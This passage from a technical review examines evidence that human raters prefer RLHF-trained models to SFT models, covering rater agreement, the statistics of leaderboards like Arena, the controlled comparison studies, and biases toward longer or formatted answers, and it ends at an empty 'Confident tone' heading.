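Ouyang and colleagues found that the raters who supplied InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and that a separate group hired for testing agreed 77.3% of the time. For comparison, they cite 73% agreement among researchers in an earlier study of summaries. The separate group had taken no screening test, so agreement at this level doesn't depend on screening.

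These are raw figures, and two people tossing coins would agree half the time. Chance-corrected measures subtract that. The usual form is

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. If two verdicts are equally common, $p_e$ is 0.5, and 72.6% becomes about 0.45, while 77.3% becomes about 0.55. An agreement of 72.6% is what would result if raters were unanimous on 45% of the pairs and tossed coins for the other 55%.

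The correction depends heavily on $p_e$. If raters gave one verdict 80% of the time and the other 20%, chance agreement would be 68%, and the same 72.6% agreement would give a corrected score of 0.14. Gwet's coefficients estimate chance agreement differently and would give about 0.60 in the same case. For Llama 2, Meta used Gwet's AC2, which also gives partial credit when two raters choose neighboring points on a scale. Its values ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, depending on which models the raters were comparing. Comparing those values with the 0.45 for OpenAI's raters doesn't show which group agreed more, because the scales and the corrections both differ.

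### Careless raters and divided readers

Low agreement can come from carelessness or from honest differences of taste, and the usual statistics can't tell them apart. Imagine two large panels that compare many pairs of stories, one plain and one ornate:

| | Panel with two tastes | Panel of guessers |
|---|---|---|
| How readers choose | 60% always pick the plain story, 40% always the ornate one | Everyone picks the plain story 60% of the time, at random |
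| Votes for plain stories | 60% | 60% |
| Agreement between two readers | 52% | 52% |
| Agreement corrected for chance | 0 | 0 |
| Same reader, same pair, asked twice | 100% | 52% |

They differ only in the last row. An experimenter can check which kind of panel she has by showing some pairs to the same person twice, some time apart and with the order switched. A few pairs with an obvious winner also help find people who aren't reading.

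Careless votes pull the win rate in a two-model comparison toward 50%. If 10% of the decisive verdicts in the worked example were replaced with random ones, the 66.7% would fall to 65%. Such noise hides a lead more often than it creates one. It does more harm in a ranking of many closely matched models. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) cites a case in which making 10% of the votes random moved two models by up to five places.

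Differences in taste are a finding in themselves, and a majority vote hides more of them as more readers judge each pair. If three readers from the panel with two tastes vote on each pair, plain stories win about 65% of the pairs. With 101 readers per pair, they win about 98%.

A single reward model can do the same thing in training. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a 60–40 split corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.41. If the SFT model writes plain and ornate stories equally often, the exact solution given earlier implies that the ideal RLHF model would write plain ones 60% of the time with $\beta = 1$ but 98% with $\beta = 0.1$. The reward model has learned the average correctly, but it can't represent the two groups of people behind that average. Recording which rater gave each verdict takes almost no effort and makes it possible to check for such groups later.

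### Repeated prompts and repeated raters

The intervals so far treat every verdict as a separate piece of evidence. That is wrong when several verdicts share a prompt or a rater, and the mistake makes the intervals too narrow. A useful approximation for the loss is the design effect:

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

where $m$ is the number of verdicts in each group and $\rho$ is the correlation between verdicts in the same group. Dividing the number of verdicts by the design effect gives the number of independent verdicts they are worth.

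Hou and colleagues had two people judge each prompt but don't say how they combined the two verdicts. Treating all 800 verdicts as independent would narrow the interval around 57.5% to about plus or minus 2.3 points. But if the two verdicts on a prompt have a correlation of 0.45, the 800 carry only as much information as about 550 independent ones, and the margin is 2.7 points. The same correction applies when many pairs come from one ranking.

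Repeated raters can have a larger effect, because each one usually judges many prompts. Suppose five people judge 80 of the 400 prompts each, and their personal leanings toward one model produce a correlation of only 0.05. The design effect is nearly 5, so the margin grows from 3 points to about 7, and the interval around 57.5% barely excludes 50%. The narrower interval is fine for a claim about what these five people prefer, but a claim about raters in general needs the wider one.

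The practical remedy is to resample whole groups of verdicts. A program draws 400 prompts at random from the original 400, allowing repeats, takes every verdict on each, and recomputes the win rate. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results is the interval. Resampling raters instead, each with all their verdicts, accounts for the same person judging many prompts, but we can't learn much about people in general from five raters, however we calculate the interval.

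### Public voting sites

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and LMArena, collects verdicts on a far larger scale. A visitor to the site types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names after the vote. On November 22, Arena (2026) reported 9.2 million votes on 427 models for its text leaderboard. Arena began in 2023 as an academic project and is now a company. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) put its annualized revenue from paid evaluations at $100 million.

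The leaderboard's models are mostly finished products, which differ in far more than RLHF, so it provides little direct evidence of the effect of preference training. Its methods and problems are still instructive because many developers use its votes to choose between versions of a model.

Averaging win rates would be unfair on such a site because some models face stronger opponents than others. Arena instead fits the Bradley-Terry formula, with one score per model in place of one reward per answer. The fit finds the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. According to Huang and colleagues, Arena has counted each win as two wins and each tie as one win and one loss. In the worked example, this gives 460 wins in 800, which is 57.5% again. Leaving ties out stretches Arena's scale, as it did the scale in that example. In one snapshot, Arena's leading Google model scored 29 points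 above a cheaper Google model with ties included and 36 points above it without them.

The formula lets Arena rank models it has never compared directly. If model A beats B 57.5% of the time and B beats C at the same rate, the gaps add up to about 105 points, and A should beat C about 65% of the time. This works only if preferences fit on a single scale. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) adds that the sample of votes must be unbiased and that a chain of comparisons must connect every model to every other.

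Differences in taste also cause problems here. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) used real Arena votes to simulate users whose rankings of 20 leading models varied by type of prompt. It then tested whether the top of a single Bradley-Terry ranking was stable, meaning roughly that no sizable group of users would be better served by a model outside that top group. In some simulations, the top four or top five models failed this test. The groups were categories of prompt rather than actual communities, so the result shows a weakness in the method but not how many real users it affects.

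Arena can correct some biases by adding terms to the formula it fits, which is how it adjusts for the style of answers. In May 2026 it began counting votes from ordinary chats that the site had turned into comparisons partway through. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, those voters favored the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. Arena now estimates both advantages in the fit and removes them from the scores.

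#### When a few votes decide first place

Huang and colleagues looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the top model. In a public dataset of 57,477 Arena votes, removing just two moved one version of GPT-4 ahead of another into first place. In those two votes, the second-placed version had lost to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. Upsets like these have the most influence on a Bradley-Terry score because the fitted model gives them a low probability.

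*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) reports that removing five votes, or reversing three, was enough to change the leader in a dataset of the same size. Under a stricter test, the new leader's confidence interval had to lie entirely above the old leader's. Meeting it took about 13 times as many changes on average across the paper's datasets. Changing votes at random barely affected the overall order.

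These results show that first place was close to a tie and that a rank without an interval is a poor summary, but not that the whole ranking is arbitrary. First place was also close to a tie in November 2026, when Arena's top model led by 7 points, which corresponds to an expected win rate of about 51%. Arena now publishes a "rank spread" for each model, the best and worst places that the confidence intervals allow, which is much better to quote than a single rank.

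Choosing prompts and raters carefully seems to make the top ranking more stable. In MT-bench, a test with 80 designed questions and expert raters, Huang and colleagues had to drop 92 of 3,355 human verdicts to change the leader. But the dataset has only six models, so the gap between the top models may have been larger to begin with.

#### Private tests and selective release

Singh and colleagues found that some developers tested many versions privately and published only the score of the one they released. Many of the researchers were at Cohere, an AI company that had its own models on the site. They counted 27 private versions from Meta before the release of Llama 4. Picking the highest of several noisy scores inflates the result, even if all the versions are equally good. To demonstrate this, they entered the same model twice. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between.

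Arena replied that the intervals around those two scores overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. That is true, but the critics were objecting to selecting the luckier score. The two sides mainly disagree about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues reported simulated gains of about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. Arena objected that these figures depend on how much the simulated versions differ, which the critics had chosen. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and said it shrinks as new votes arrive.

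A rough calculation supports Arena on how much of the gain is due to luck. If 10 identical models each had an interval of plus or minus 21 points, as in the critics' experiment, the highest scorer would be rated about 16 points too high on average. A gain of 50 or 100 points would require real differences between the versions, so Arena's voters would actually prefer the chosen one. Collecting new votes would remove the part of the gain due to luck, but not the part due to that preference.

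A model with a higher win rate may not be better in general. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned models on mixtures with different amounts of Arena data. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% lifted the win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and uses an AI judge, so the result may not carry over to its human voters. Even so, differences in training data can mislead any comparison of training methods. These models all had supervised training, and the win rate doubled because the training data resembled the test.

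Arena has adopted some of the critics' proposals. Since September 2025 it has marked the score of a privately tested model as "preliminary" until enough votes arrive after release, according to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog*. It also now keeps a public list of retired models. But it hasn't met the critics' main demand, that every score be published. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* still allows developers to test several versions and receive the results privately.

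#### Standards that rise over time

Votes from different years may also be hard to compare, because voters can become more critical over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu's *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) studied 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on models that had not changed. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an average of 17.1%. The share was higher among later arrivals to the site than earlier ones, but it also rose among people who kept returning, so new voters can't account for all of the increase.

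The extra "both are bad" votes replaced wins and losses, while the share of ties stayed the same. Among votes with a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024. A win rate calculated over all votes would therefore have fallen even though neither the models nor their order had changed. Scores on a scale from 1 to 7 can drift in the same way. An experimenter comparing an RLHF model rated this year with an SFT model rated last year should therefore have the same raters judge both again, side by side.

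## What raters chose when RLHF models met their SFT starting points

Since 2020, several groups have asked people to compare a model trained on human preferences with an SFT model of the same family. The preference-trained model usually wins, but its lead ranges from very large to barely detectable, depending largely on what the prompts ask for. Most of the models are old and far weaker than those of late 2026, so these tests are better evidence of where the common claim came from than of how large the effect would be today.

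### Summaries of Reddit posts

The first large test was on summarization rather than chat. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained OpenAI models to summarize Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. Their SFT models imitated summaries that posters had added to their own posts. Their RLHF models were the SFT models trained further on human comparisons of summaries.

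Raters then compared each model's summary with the one the post's author had written. They preferred the summary from an RLHF model with 1.3 billion parameters 61% of the time, and the summary from an SFT model ten times as large 43% of the time. Based on these two rates, the Bradley-Terry formula estimates that raters would prefer the small RLHF model's summary to the large SFT model's about 67% of the time in a direct comparison.

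Raters also scored summaries from 1 to 7 for overall quality. The RLHF model with 6.7 billion parameters earned a 7 for 45% of its summaries, against 20% for the SFT model of the same size and 23% for the human-written summaries that the SFT model was trained to imitate. The RLHF model's biggest advantage was in covering the important points of the post, which is easier in a longer summary. Length accounts for about a third of the gap between the RLHF and SFT models.

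This is good evidence about a narrow task. Every model ran at temperature 0, where it always picks the most likely token, because that gave the best summaries. This setting suits a test of quality, but it doesn't show how varied a model's outputs can be.

### InstructGPT against its SFT baseline

InstructGPT applied the same method to general requests. At 175 billion parameters, raters preferred the RLHF model to the SFT baseline, but Ouyang and colleagues published those win rates only as points on graphs, without exact figures. They found that GPT-3 did worst, a well-crafted prompt improved it, SFT improved it further, and PPO did best. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the PPO stage made little difference to raters' preferences.

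The RLHF model used more data and computing than the SFT baseline. The SFT stage used 13,000 prompts. RLHF added rankings for 33,000 prompts and reinforcement learning on another 31,000, and training the RLHF model took about twelve times as much computing as training the SFT baseline. The result therefore shows that adding preference training to SFT helps, which is what a developer usually wants to know, but it doesn't show that raters' time is better spent comparing answers than writing them. Testing that would require another SFT model, trained on as many extra written answers as the same money could buy.

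### Tests from 2023 and 2024

A 2023 experiment with a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model shows how much raters' preference for RLHF can depend on the prompts. Human raters compared an RLHF version trained with PPO with an SFT version, using English prompts that neither had seen in training. They preferred the RLHF model 62% to 5% on harmlessness prompts and 44% to 30% on helpfulness prompts. Counting the rest as ties and splitting them evenly gives win rates of about 79% and 57%, or 68% for an equal mix of the two sets. Much of that 68% would come from better handling of dangerous requests, which is an improvement, but refusing a request is clearly not following an instruction.

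Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, wanted an open replication, partly because people had begun to doubt that reinforcement learning mattered. OpenAI had revealed that among its "instruct" models only Davinci003 used PPO, and its predecessor Davinci002 already worked very well. Dubois and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on 10,000 examples, collected human comparisons of its answers to another 10,000 instructions, and used the comparisons to train the same SFT model further with several different methods. Sharing a starting point makes the test cleaner than InstructGPT's, where the baseline and the RLHF model had different SFT training.

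In AlpacaFarm's human evaluation, the SFT model won 44% of its comparisons with Davinci003, and PPO raised this to 55%. The Bradley-Terry formula implies that the PPO model should beat the SFT model about 61% of the time. The 805 evaluation instructions include both questions about software tools and requests to turn a Martin Luther King speech into a rap song, so the overall win rate is weak evidence about creative requests in particular.

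Alibaba's *Qwen Technical Report* (2023) gives the limited creativity of SFT models as a reason for using RLHF, but its evaluation didn't measure creativity separately. Three raters ranked answers to 300 Chinese instructions covering creative writing, knowledge, language understanding, code and mathematics. They judged helpfulness, informativeness, validity and "other relevant factors". The RLHF version of the 14-billion-parameter model did clearly better against GPT-3.5 than the SFT version. The report shows the results in a chart without exact values and doesn't give separate results for the writing prompts.

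#### ChatGLM by type of task

Hou and colleagues did separate them. Their overall result for ChatGLM, 30% wins, 15% losses and 55% ties, hides large differences between eight kinds of prompt, with 50 prompts in each:

| Type of prompt | RLHF wins | Ties | SFT wins | Wins plus half the ties |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Creative writing | 40% | 52% | 8% | 66% |
| Role-play | 42% | 42% | 16% | 63% |
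| Knowledge | 36% | 50% | 14% | 61% |
| Programming | 22% | 72% | 6% | 58% |
| Semantic extraction | 30% | 50% | 20% | 55% |
| Multilingual | 32% | 44% | 24% | 54% |
| Logic | 20% | 64% | 16% | 52% |
| Mathematics | 16% | 70% | 14% | 51% |

Allowing for chance in the choice of prompts, the interval is roughly 57% to 75% for creative writing and 43% to 59% for mathematics, so the mathematics result is consistent with no gain. These are the best and worst of eight categories, and singling them out exaggerates the contrast, but a separate test found a similar pattern. When GPT-4 scored answers from 1 to 10 on a public set of Chinese questions, RLHF raised the writing score from 7.45 to 7.92, while the mathematics score barely changed, from 5.87 to 5.85.

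Hou and colleagues suggest that human preferences depend more on style and formatting than on deep reasoning, and that their reward model learned the same preference. The gain in programming surprised them, since the reward model had trouble finding errors in code. But most of the programming prompts asked for practical guidance, such as how to set up software on Linux, so raters could prefer a response for its clear explanation, without it needing any difficult code.

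This result is probably the best support in these early tests for the claim that RLHF makes chat models more creative, but it doesn't establish it. Raters chose the more suitable answer, and the guidelines for the training comparisons covered meeting the prompt's requirements, accuracy, logical consistency, fluency and safety, but not originality. The RLHF model's answers were also nearly a quarter longer.

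RLHF also damaged some abilities. Afterwards, the model sometimes produced invalid JSON (a strict data format that other programs read) and called itself "an AI assistant" when asked its name, although SFT had taught it to answer "ChatGLM". To prevent this, Hou and colleagues mixed a little more SFT on human-written answers into the RLHF stage.

### Newer tests on writing and paraphrasing

*Writing-Zero* (2025) describes reinforcement learning for writing tasks, with a reward model that compares two pieces instead of scoring one alone. Human raters compared the trained model with its own SFT base on 166 items. They judged the two models the same on 106 items, nearly two thirds of the total, and the trained model better on 47 and worse on 13. Splitting ties evenly gives the trained model a win rate of 60%, with an interval of about 56% to 65%, so the improvement seems real.

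To test whether the unusual reward model was responsible for the improvement, the same evaluation compared the new model with a version trained on an ordinary single-score reward. The new model won 28 comparisons, tied 120 and lost 18, a lead small enough that chance could plausibly explain it. Preference training helped this writing model, but it is much less clear that the new reward model helped more than an ordinary one.

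*Enhancing Paraphrase Type Generation* (2025) tested a stricter task, in which a model must rewrite a sentence using a specified kind of change, such as a different word order. People ranked 260 sets of four paraphrases, one from each model. They were told to put any that made the wrong change last, so the rankings partly reflect correctness. The SFT model came first in 33% of sets. The DPO model came first more often, though the paper reports its share as 40% in one passage and 49% in another. The two models are also labeled with different training datasets, so the advantage may come partly from the data.

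### Win rates that test something else

The figures people quote most often for this claim mostly come from comparisons other than RLHF against SFT. The best known is that raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time. GPT-3 is a base model with no tuning for chat, so the 85% combines whatever SFT and RLHF each contributed. Ouyang and colleagues reduced the figure to 71% just by giving GPT-3 a prompt with examples of how to follow instructions. The finding that raters preferred a small InstructGPT to a GPT-3 a hundred times its size has the same limitation.

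Anthropic trained its 2022 assistant with RLHF but skipped SFT, the usual stage of imitating written answers, so the assistant has no SFT starting point to compare it with. RLHF started instead from a model that Anthropic had trained to behave as if a description of a helpful assistant always preceded the conversation. Improvements over that model show what RLHF adds to good prompting.

For Llama 2, Meta's human study compared the finished chat models with other developers' models, including ChatGPT. Meta also tracked progress from SFT through successive rounds of RLHF, but it used its own reward models and GPT-4 as judges. A model trained to score well with a reward model will tend to do so whether or not people prefer its answers. Meta used GPT-4 as a check for this reason, and the advantage was smaller under GPT-4's judgments.

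Google reported that its open model Gemma had a 61.2% win rate against a Mistral chat model in human evaluation on prompts that covered creative writing and following instructions. This is the figure that sounds most like the common claim about RLHF. It is useful for choosing between the two models, but it doesn't show whether RLHF helped or hurt Gemma, because the Mistral model came from a different company and was trained on different data.

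### Why preference training might go beyond imitation

The Llama 2 report gives two reasons why RLHF should beat SFT. First, human annotators vary a lot in how well they write, and an SFT model learns that whole range, including the careless answers. People agree more about which of two answers is better than about how to write one, so a reward model quickly learns to penalize bad answers. Second, as described earlier, imitation stops at the level of the best annotators, but people can judge answers that they couldn't have written.

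Stiennon and colleagues had made an early version of the first point, that the SFT objective rewards a model for giving probability to every human example, including the poor ones. They added that the objective doesn't separate serious mistakes from minor ones, so it can penalize inventing a fact no more than choosing the wrong synonym. Deleting bad examples would fix the first problem but not the second, so the second seems a better argument for preference training than the one about careless annotators.

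The results also fit the idea that SFT has a ceiling, since the SFT models matched the writers they imitated and the RLHF models passed them. But those writers were Reddit users adding a quick line to their own posts, not the most skilled annotators available. Human-written text can be easy to beat. In the same project, raters preferred the first three sentences of a news article to the reference summary in a standard news dataset.

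Meta also had some evidence of a ceiling. Its researchers checked 180 examples by hand and found that the SFT model's answers were often as good as the annotators' own. If those examples were typical, more examples from the same annotators would have taught the model little, and it was reasonable for Meta to spend its money on comparisons. But the check doesn't show whether better writers could have taught the model more.

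The claim that people can judge what they can't write is still an interpretation, since none of these studies tested it directly. An experimenter could test it by having one group of people write answers while a similar group spends the same number of hours comparing model answers. She could then train the same starting model on each set of data and ask new raters to choose between the results. She could also repeat the experiment with professional novelists instead of ordinary contractors. If the advantage of comparisons then disappeared, the problem with SFT would have been its examples, but if it persisted, Meta's account would look much stronger.

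### Better examples as a rival explanation

There is good evidence that an SFT model's quality depends much more on which examples it learns from than on how many. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0, using about a million examples from each. Raters scored both models below the SFT baseline, which had learned from OpenAI's far smaller set of written answers, and about the same as GPT-3 with a good prompt. Researchers could therefore easily build a weak SFT baseline by accident, and RLHF would look very effective in comparison.

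In 2023, researchers from Meta and academia built LIMA by fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on just 1,000 carefully chosen examples, with no preference training. In a human study with 300 test prompts, raters judged LIMA's answers equal to or better in 65% of cases than those of Davinci003, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback. The figure was 58% against Google's Bard and 43% against GPT-4.

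Those percentages count ties in LIMA's favor, so the 43% means that raters preferred GPT-4 in the other 57% of comparisons. The results show that a model can perform well without preference training, but they can't show that careful SFT equals RLHF, because LIMA and its opponents also had different base models. Applying RLHF to LIMA itself and measuring any improvement would have been more informative.

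#### A controlled test from 2026

Sencar, Beka and colleagues (2026), in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, came closer to that experiment. Seven experts in Islamic ethics, theology and law spent about a year producing 2,800 example answers and 5,400 preference pairs. The researchers trained three versions of a small Gemma 3 model: one on general chat data alone, one with the experts' examples added, and one with the preference pairs added as well. Three of the senior experts then judged answers to 150 new questions without knowing which version had produced them.

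| What the researchers added | New version wins | Old version wins | Ties | Both fail |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Expert examples | 51.3% | 14.4% | 19.8% | 14.4% |
| Expert preference pairs, after the examples | 28.0% | 20.9% | 36.4% | 14.7% |

The examples made a large difference, while the preference pairs made a small one that chance could explain ($p = 0.166$ when each question counts once). This is fairly direct evidence that better examples can produce the improvements people credit to preference training.

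But the experiment doesn't settle the question. Sencar and colleagues call their middle model "SFT-Only", which is misleading because all three models went through DPO on about 190,000 general preference pairs. The experiment compares two kinds of extra data within one training recipe, and the expert pairs made up less than 3% of the preference data in the version that used them.

The model may also have had little left to learn from the pairs. In 91% of them, an expert had written the winning answer, and the pairs came from the same curation work as the examples, so DPO often trained the model to prefer an answer it had just learned to imitate. During training, the model never produced new answers for someone to judge, which is the part of RLHF that Meta's argument relies on.

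The judges' ratings were also noisy. On the comparison that tested the preference pairs, their agreement corrected for chance was only 0.036, where 0 is what guessing would produce, so a modest improvement could easily go unnoticed. The expert examples raised the average answer length from 152 words to 340, so some of their apparent benefit may come from length. Length can't explain the result for the preference pairs, because the two versions compared wrote answers of almost the same length.

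### Choosing the best of several answers

A developer can use a reward model without reinforcement learning. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the unchanged SFT model generates $n$ answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring answer.

This can produce surprisingly high win rates. Suppose that a rater can rank any set of answers without ties, and that the reward model agrees with her perfectly. Take the best of $n$ answers and compare it with one more answer from the same SFT model. Each of the $n+1$ answers is equally likely to be the best of them all, so the extra answer wins only once in $n+1$ times:

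$$P(\text{best of } n \text{ wins}) = \frac{n}{n+1}$$

With four answers to choose from, the win rate is 80%. That is higher than most of RLHF's win rates over SFT in these tests, even though every answer came from the SFT model.

Real reward models are much less reliable. The reward model for ChatGLM's larger model agreed with human choices in about 65% of test pairs. If a reward model picks the better of two answers with probability $a$, its choice beats a third answer with probability $(1+a)/3$. This assumes that its mistakes are unrelated to how good the answers are. At $a = 0.65$, the probability is 55%, so choosing between two answers with even a poor reward model comes fairly close to the 57.5% that ChatGLM's RLHF achieved.

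Dubois and colleagues tested best-of-$n$ with as many as 1,024 answers per prompt. It beat every other method in their study except PPO, even though it doesn't train the SFT model any further. PPO's lead suggests that reinforcement learning adds something beyond selection. But best-of-$n$ may also have lost because searching through 1,024 answers tends to turn up ones that the reward model overrates, in which case a smaller $n$ might have done better.

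Two of the methods that lost to PPO used the same kind of feedback to train the model by imitation. One continued SFT on the answer that the rater had preferred in each pair. The other, expert iteration, generated many answers to new instructions and fine-tuned on the highest scorers. Imitating the best answers was evidently not enough to match PPO in that setting. However, Meta used a similar method for most of Llama 2's development. Until the fourth version of its RLHF model, it fine-tuned on the best of several sampled answers, and only then added PPO. Much of what the Llama 2 report credits to RLHF therefore also came from imitation, using the model's own best answers instead of the annotators'.

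The success of best-of-$n$ supports the value of preference data, since the method needs human comparisons to train its reward model. But it undermines the inference from a high win rate to new ability. If an SFT model writes one good story in ten, a method that finds the good story will please raters nearly every time, even though the model could already write it. RLHF can give readers the same benefit without necessarily adding new ability, and it takes less computation per response than best-of-$n$ because the trained model needs to write only one answer.

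### Reinforcement learning without human comparisons

Recent work raises the further possibility that human comparisons aren't needed either. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, trained models on 13,000 prompts for instruction following, writing and decision support. The reward combined two kinds described earlier, rubric rewards and verifiable rewards, with an AI judge's overall score for the answer. Language models wrote the criteria and the checking programs before training began. With all three parts scaled from 0 to 1, the reward was

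$$R = \frac{s_r + s_c + \alpha s_g}{2 + \alpha}$$

where $s_r$ is the score on the criteria, $s_c$ the share of programmed checks that the answer passed, $s_g$ the overall score, and $\alpha$ the weight on that overall score. For prompts with nothing a program could check, the reward left out $s_c$ and divided by $1+\alpha$.

The method used no human preference judgments, yet all four models that Weng and colleagues trained improved. Their average scores on five public benchmarks for instruction following, writing and general requests rose by 4.7 to 8.7 points. The largest single gain was on a creative writing benchmark, where a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 59.4 to 79.8.

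These are benchmark scores, so they can't be compared directly with the human win rates for ChatGLM or *Writing-Zero*. Most of the four models were also finished chat models rather than plain SFT checkpoints, and the AI judge's own training probably reflected a good deal of human taste. But the gains suggest that explicit criteria and an AI judge could produce some of the improvement that people usually credit to human comparisons.

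## Length, formatting and confidence as rival explanations

A model can win a comparison because its answers are better, or because they have some feature that raters tend to like regardless of quality. Take an RLHF model and its SFT parent that write equally good answers. The RLHF model's answer is the longer one in 80% of pairs, and raters choosing between two equal answers pick the longer one 60% of the time. The RLHF model then wins

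$$0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.56$$

of its comparisons with no gain in quality. That is close to the 57.5% that ChatGLM's RLHF model achieved, with answers nearly a quarter longer than its SFT version's.

More generally, if one model's answer is longer in a share $q$ of pairs, and raters pick the longer of two equal answers with probability $p$, that model's win rate is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + 2\left(q - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

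The same formula works for headings, a confident tone or any other feature. It gives a win rate of exactly 50% if raters don't care about the feature or if neither model has it more often. In this example, even a model whose answer is always longer wins only 60% of the time, so a preference of that size can't explain a 70% win rate by itself.

### Length

A longer answer has room for more facts, examples and warnings, and raters easily notice when an answer leaves something out. Spotting padding or checking an extra claim takes more work. Raters may therefore prefer a longer answer because it is more complete, because they missed its padding or errors, or both.

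Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, collected human verdicts on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages, mainly to test AI judges. Fifteen trained annotators spent an average of 12 minutes on each pair, answered five questions about it and explained every choice. Averaged over questions and languages, they favored the longer answer 60.2% of the time, after an adjustment for ties. The figure depends a great deal on the question:

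| Which answer is better on... | Longer answer preferred, English | Longer answer preferred, average of seven languages |
|---|---:|---:|
| Overall quality | 60.9% | 67.8% |
| Relevance | 58.6% | 65.4% |
| Naturalness | 49.9% | 59.4% |
| Truthfulness | 50.1% | 57.2% |
| Safety | 49.7% | 51.0% |

In English, annotators leaned toward longer answers when judging whether a response completed the request, but not when judging whether it was true. This suggests that they valued fuller coverage and didn't take length as a sign of accuracy. However, most truthfulness verdicts were ties, which pulls the truthfulness figure toward 50%. The longer answers may also have been better, so 60.9% doesn't measure how often people choose the longer of two equally good answers. Only one annotator labeled each pair, and the very high figure for Hindi (86.7% on overall quality) could reflect the taste of a few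 people.

In *PARIKSHA*, Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024) examined how the preference for longer answers changes with the difference in length. Workers across India, many from rural and marginalized communities, compared answers from 30 models in ten Indian languages, with three people judging each pair. They slightly preferred the longer answer, and the preference grew with the difference in length. When the difference was 40 to 100 words, a GPT-4 judge picked the longer answer about 60% of the time, and people were slightly more biased than the AI judge. Above 100 words, the preference weakened. Watts and colleagues suggest that some of the longest answers contained gibberish, since many of the models were poor at these languages.

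The two projects differ on whether people or AI judges favor longer answers more. In *PRIMEAPE*, ten of the twelve AI judges favored longer answers more often than the human annotators did. On overall quality, the judges and annotators differed very little when the two answers were within 25% of each other in length, but by 9.1 percentage points when one answer was at least twice as long as the other. AI judges are therefore a poor way to check whether length influenced human annotators.

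#### How training magnifies a small preference

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied how much of RLHF's improvement comes from length. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three public preference datasets. WebGPT has human judgments of answers to general questions, Stack uses upvotes on technical answers, and RLCD has artificially generated preferences about conversations.

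Raters preferred the longer answer in only 55.7% of the WebGPT pairs. But the scores from the reward model trained on those pairs had a correlation of 0.72 with length among answers to the same prompt. The model predicted the human choice only 61.5% of the time, not much better than always picking the longer answer. Singhal and colleagues found that the reward models learned little from most pairs, and that their confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly followed length.

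Reinforcement learning can then magnify the preference again. A 55.7% preference for long answers corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.23 under the Bradley-Terry formula. If an SFT model writes long and short answers equally often, the ideal RLHF model with $\beta = 0.1$ would write long ones about 91% of the time, according to the exact solution given earlier.

To separate length from other improvements, Singhal and colleagues sorted answers into bands 20 tokens wide and compared the rewards of SFT and RLHF answers within each band. A gain within a band can't come from moving to longer answers. They also trained models with a reward that depended only on how close an answer came to a target length.

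| Dataset | Average length, SFT → RLHF (tokens) | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate of RLHF over SFT | Win rate of length-only training over SFT |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The 2% figure for WebGPT is uncertain because few of the SFT and RLHF answers had similar lengths. The figure was 15% with a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together. The win rates come from AI judges, which may also favor longer answers.

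Still, length alone didn't determine the judges' preferences. When Singhal and colleagues generated eight SFT answers per prompt and kept the longest, those answers won only 48% of comparisons on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD, even though they were longer than the answers from length-only training. Rewarding length must therefore have changed something besides length. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetition, so the model had to add description to make its answers longer.

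These models were small, and the results vary too much between datasets to give a general figure for RLHF. In the 2020 summarization study, length explained about a third of the gap in human scores. That study is better evidence about human preferences, though it covers a much narrower task.

### Headings and lists

Headings, bold text and numbered steps help readers find things, but they can also make a thin answer look organized. The human evidence for the effect of formatting is much weaker than for length. Watts and colleagues read some of their examples and concluded that people preferred friendlier answers, meaning ones with good formatting, everyday language and explanations with examples. They didn't measure the effect of formatting separately.

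An experimenter could measure the effect of formatting by showing raters the same text in two forms, once as plain paragraphs and once with headings and lists. If they prefer the formatted version 55% of the time, that rate measures the effect for those prompts. The test needs a range of prompts, since a numbered list suits a recipe but not most short stories. It also needs to display the formatting as users would see it, because otherwise raters may be judging stray asterisks and number signs.

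### Confident tone

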